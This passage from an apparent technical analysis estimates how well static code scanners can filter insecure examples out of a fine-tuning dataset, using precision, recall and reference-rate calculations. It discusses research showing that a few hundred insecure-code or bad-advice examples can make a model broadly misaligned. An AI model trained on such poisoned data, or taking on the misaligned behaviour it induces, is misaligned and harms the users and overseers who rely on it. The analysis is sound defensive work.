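One version of Improta's data was 5% insecure, so it can also be used to check the formula. The planted-set rates predict a precision of about 45% on that version, but Semgrep's actual precision was only 30%. That version still contained most of the safe twins, which Semgrep flags far more often than other safe code.

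### What the safe examples are like

The next table keeps recall at 62% and changes only the safe code. The scanner leaves 2,280 insecure examples in every row.

| The 94,000 safe examples | False-positive rate | Safe examples lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday GitHub functions | 1.0–1.4% | 940–1,320 | 74–80% |
| Safe code like Improta's, without twins | 4% | 3,700 | 50% |
| The same, but including 6,000 safe twins | 5.1% | 4,800 | 44% |
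| Safe twins only | 22% | 20,800 | 15% |

The first row uses the share of human-written functions that Semgrep flagged for security issues in the study by Improta and colleagues. It counts all of those flags as mistakes, although many were probably correct, so the true precision could be higher.

A developer who collects everyday functions might therefore find that three in four flags are correct, while one who collects secure answers to risky requests might find that only one in seven is. Even when twins make up 6% of the safe code, they account for more than a quarter of the safe examples lost.

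### Judging the 6,000 as a whole

If someone offers the developer only the 6,000 insecure examples, deleting the flagged ones can't help, but the number of flags might be enough reason to reject the whole set.

| Rates | Flags in 6,000 insecure examples | Flags in 6,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planted set, ordinary safe code | 3,725 | 240 |
| Planted set, safe twins | 3,725 | 1,325 |
| SecEvalPlus | 251 | 136 |
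| RiskyPy | 5,625 | 5,165 |

Even the SecEvalPlus rates, which reflect very low recall, give a gap of 115 flags. If those rates are exact and the examples are independent, the gap is about six standard deviations, far more than chance would produce. Using safe twins as the comparison shrinks the planted-set gap by about a third, but it is still very large.

The SecEvalPlus rates are much less certain, however, because they come from only 9 flags on 215 insecure programs and 3 on 132 safe ones. A 95% confidence interval for the safe rate runs from about 0.8% to 6.5%, or roughly 50 to 390 flags in 6,000 safe examples, and 251 is well inside that range. The true uncertainty is larger than this interval, because the programs come from three runs of the same tasks. Scanning more of the suspect dataset would not reduce it, since the error is in the reference rate.

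### The reference rate

Published rates for ordinary code differ by much more than the 1.9-percentage-point SecEvalPlus gap. A result of 251 flags would look alarming beside the 60 to 85 expected from Semgrep on everyday functions, but reassuring beside the 360 implied by Bandit's rate. The CodeQL rates that Schreiber and Tippe found for AI-credited Python files would give around 1,000 flags.

Using the same scanner for both datasets isn't enough if the version differs. Tang and colleagues ran three CodeQL releases on C and C++ code taken after a security fix:

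| CodeQL release | Fixed code flagged | Equivalent flags in 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.5% | 450 |
| 2024 | 13.0% | 780 |
| 2026 | 21.3% | 1,280 |

The CodeQL release, the rules and the way CodeQL read the code all changed, so the increase isn't due to the engine alone. But a developer who compared a new scan with a 2021 reference rate could easily reject a clean dataset.

The flag count also depends on who wrote the reference code. In *SecDrift*, even the models that always produced code differed by the equivalent of 270 flags per 6,000 programs.

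A well-matched reference set avoids most of these problems, but it may also show that the scanner can't tell the two kinds of code apart. At Semgrep's rates in the test by Tang and colleagues, 6,000 vulnerable examples would raise about 2,790 flags and 6,000 fixed ones about 2,870. The scanner should distinguish the two better in short answers than in the long source files used in that test.

#### A mixed dataset

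The reference rate has to be even more accurate when only part of the dataset is insecure. The expected flag rate is

$$q = f + p(r-f)$$

The 6,000 insecure examples raise the flag rate for the full 100,000 by 3.5 percentage points at the planted-set rates, 0.46 points at the RiskyPy rates and 0.11 points at the SecEvalPlus rates. No published reference rate is accurate to a tenth of a point when applied to a different dataset.

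A developer could also rearrange the formula to estimate the insecure share from the flag rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose the dataset is clean, but its flag rate is one percentage point higher than the developer assumed. The developer would then estimate that 1.7% of the examples are insecure using the planted-set rates, 13% using the RiskyPy rates and 52% using the SecEvalPlus rates. Dividing by a small gap between $r$ and $f$ magnifies any mistake in the reference rate.

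Safe twins can cause a large mistake of this kind. If the developer used the 4% rate to judge a set containing only safe twins, the formula would estimate that 31% of it was insecure. In a clean set of 100,000 examples, about 19,000 twins would raise as many extra flags as 6,000 insecure examples.

### What the calculation assumes

#### The rates carry over

None of the three pairs comes from the insecure set, whose mix of flaws could change the result considerably. If the forum estimate is right, a sixth of the set, or 1,000 examples, gives everyone full access to a file. If Bandit flagged all of those and the SecEvalPlus recall applied to the other 5,000, the total would be about 1,210 flags instead of 251.

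That would make the set much easier to reject if the reference code rarely changes permissions. It would help much less with deleting flagged examples, since about 4,790 insecure ones would remain. Missing imports or templates could instead lower recall.

#### The errors are independent

The figure of six standard deviations is correct only if each example is an independent test of the scanner, but examples written for similar tasks tend to get the same result. In *SecDrift*, the scanners flagged all 25 programs that models wrote for the plain version of the serialized-data task, and none of the programs for six other tasks.

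Suppose the 6,000 examples were 300 tasks with 20 versions each, and all versions of a task got the same result. The gap of 115 flags would then be only about 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A developer can reduce this problem by counting flagged tasks as well as flagged examples.

Misses also cluster in certain kinds of program. When two reviewers read unflagged *SecDrift* programs, they found flaws in 14 of 15 that built web pages and 7 of 15 that used cryptography, but in none of the 15 that checked certificates. A scanner with an average recall of 62% could therefore still miss almost every flaw of one type. If 1,000 of the 6,000 insecure examples had cross-site scripting flaws and the scanner missed 14 out of 15, about 930 would get through the filter.

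For the same reason, a second scanner may help less than it would if the two scanners' errors were independent. With independent errors, two scanners with 62% recall each would together miss about 870 insecure examples, compared with 2,280 for one scanner. In *SecDrift*, though, Semgrep found nothing that Bandit had missed.

#### The harm from what remains

The calculation gives the number of insecure examples left after screening but can't predict the rate of misaligned answers. If the number of insecure examples is what matters, even the RiskyPy rates may leave too many. Paulo and colleagues found that 295 examples of bad career advice were enough to cause misalignment, although those examples had no good advice mixed in. Leaving fewer than 295 of the 6,000 insecure examples would take a recall of more than 95%.

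The outlook is better if the insecure share matters more. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment from a mix of good and bad advice depended on the fraction that was bad. At the planted-set rates, the filter lowers the insecure share from 6% to 2.5%. That is half the 5% at which Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment when the questions had coding cues, although the rest of their mix was chat rather than safe code.

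Experiments also give mixed evidence on whether later training on safe examples can cancel out the insecure ones. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples, but their models could still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.
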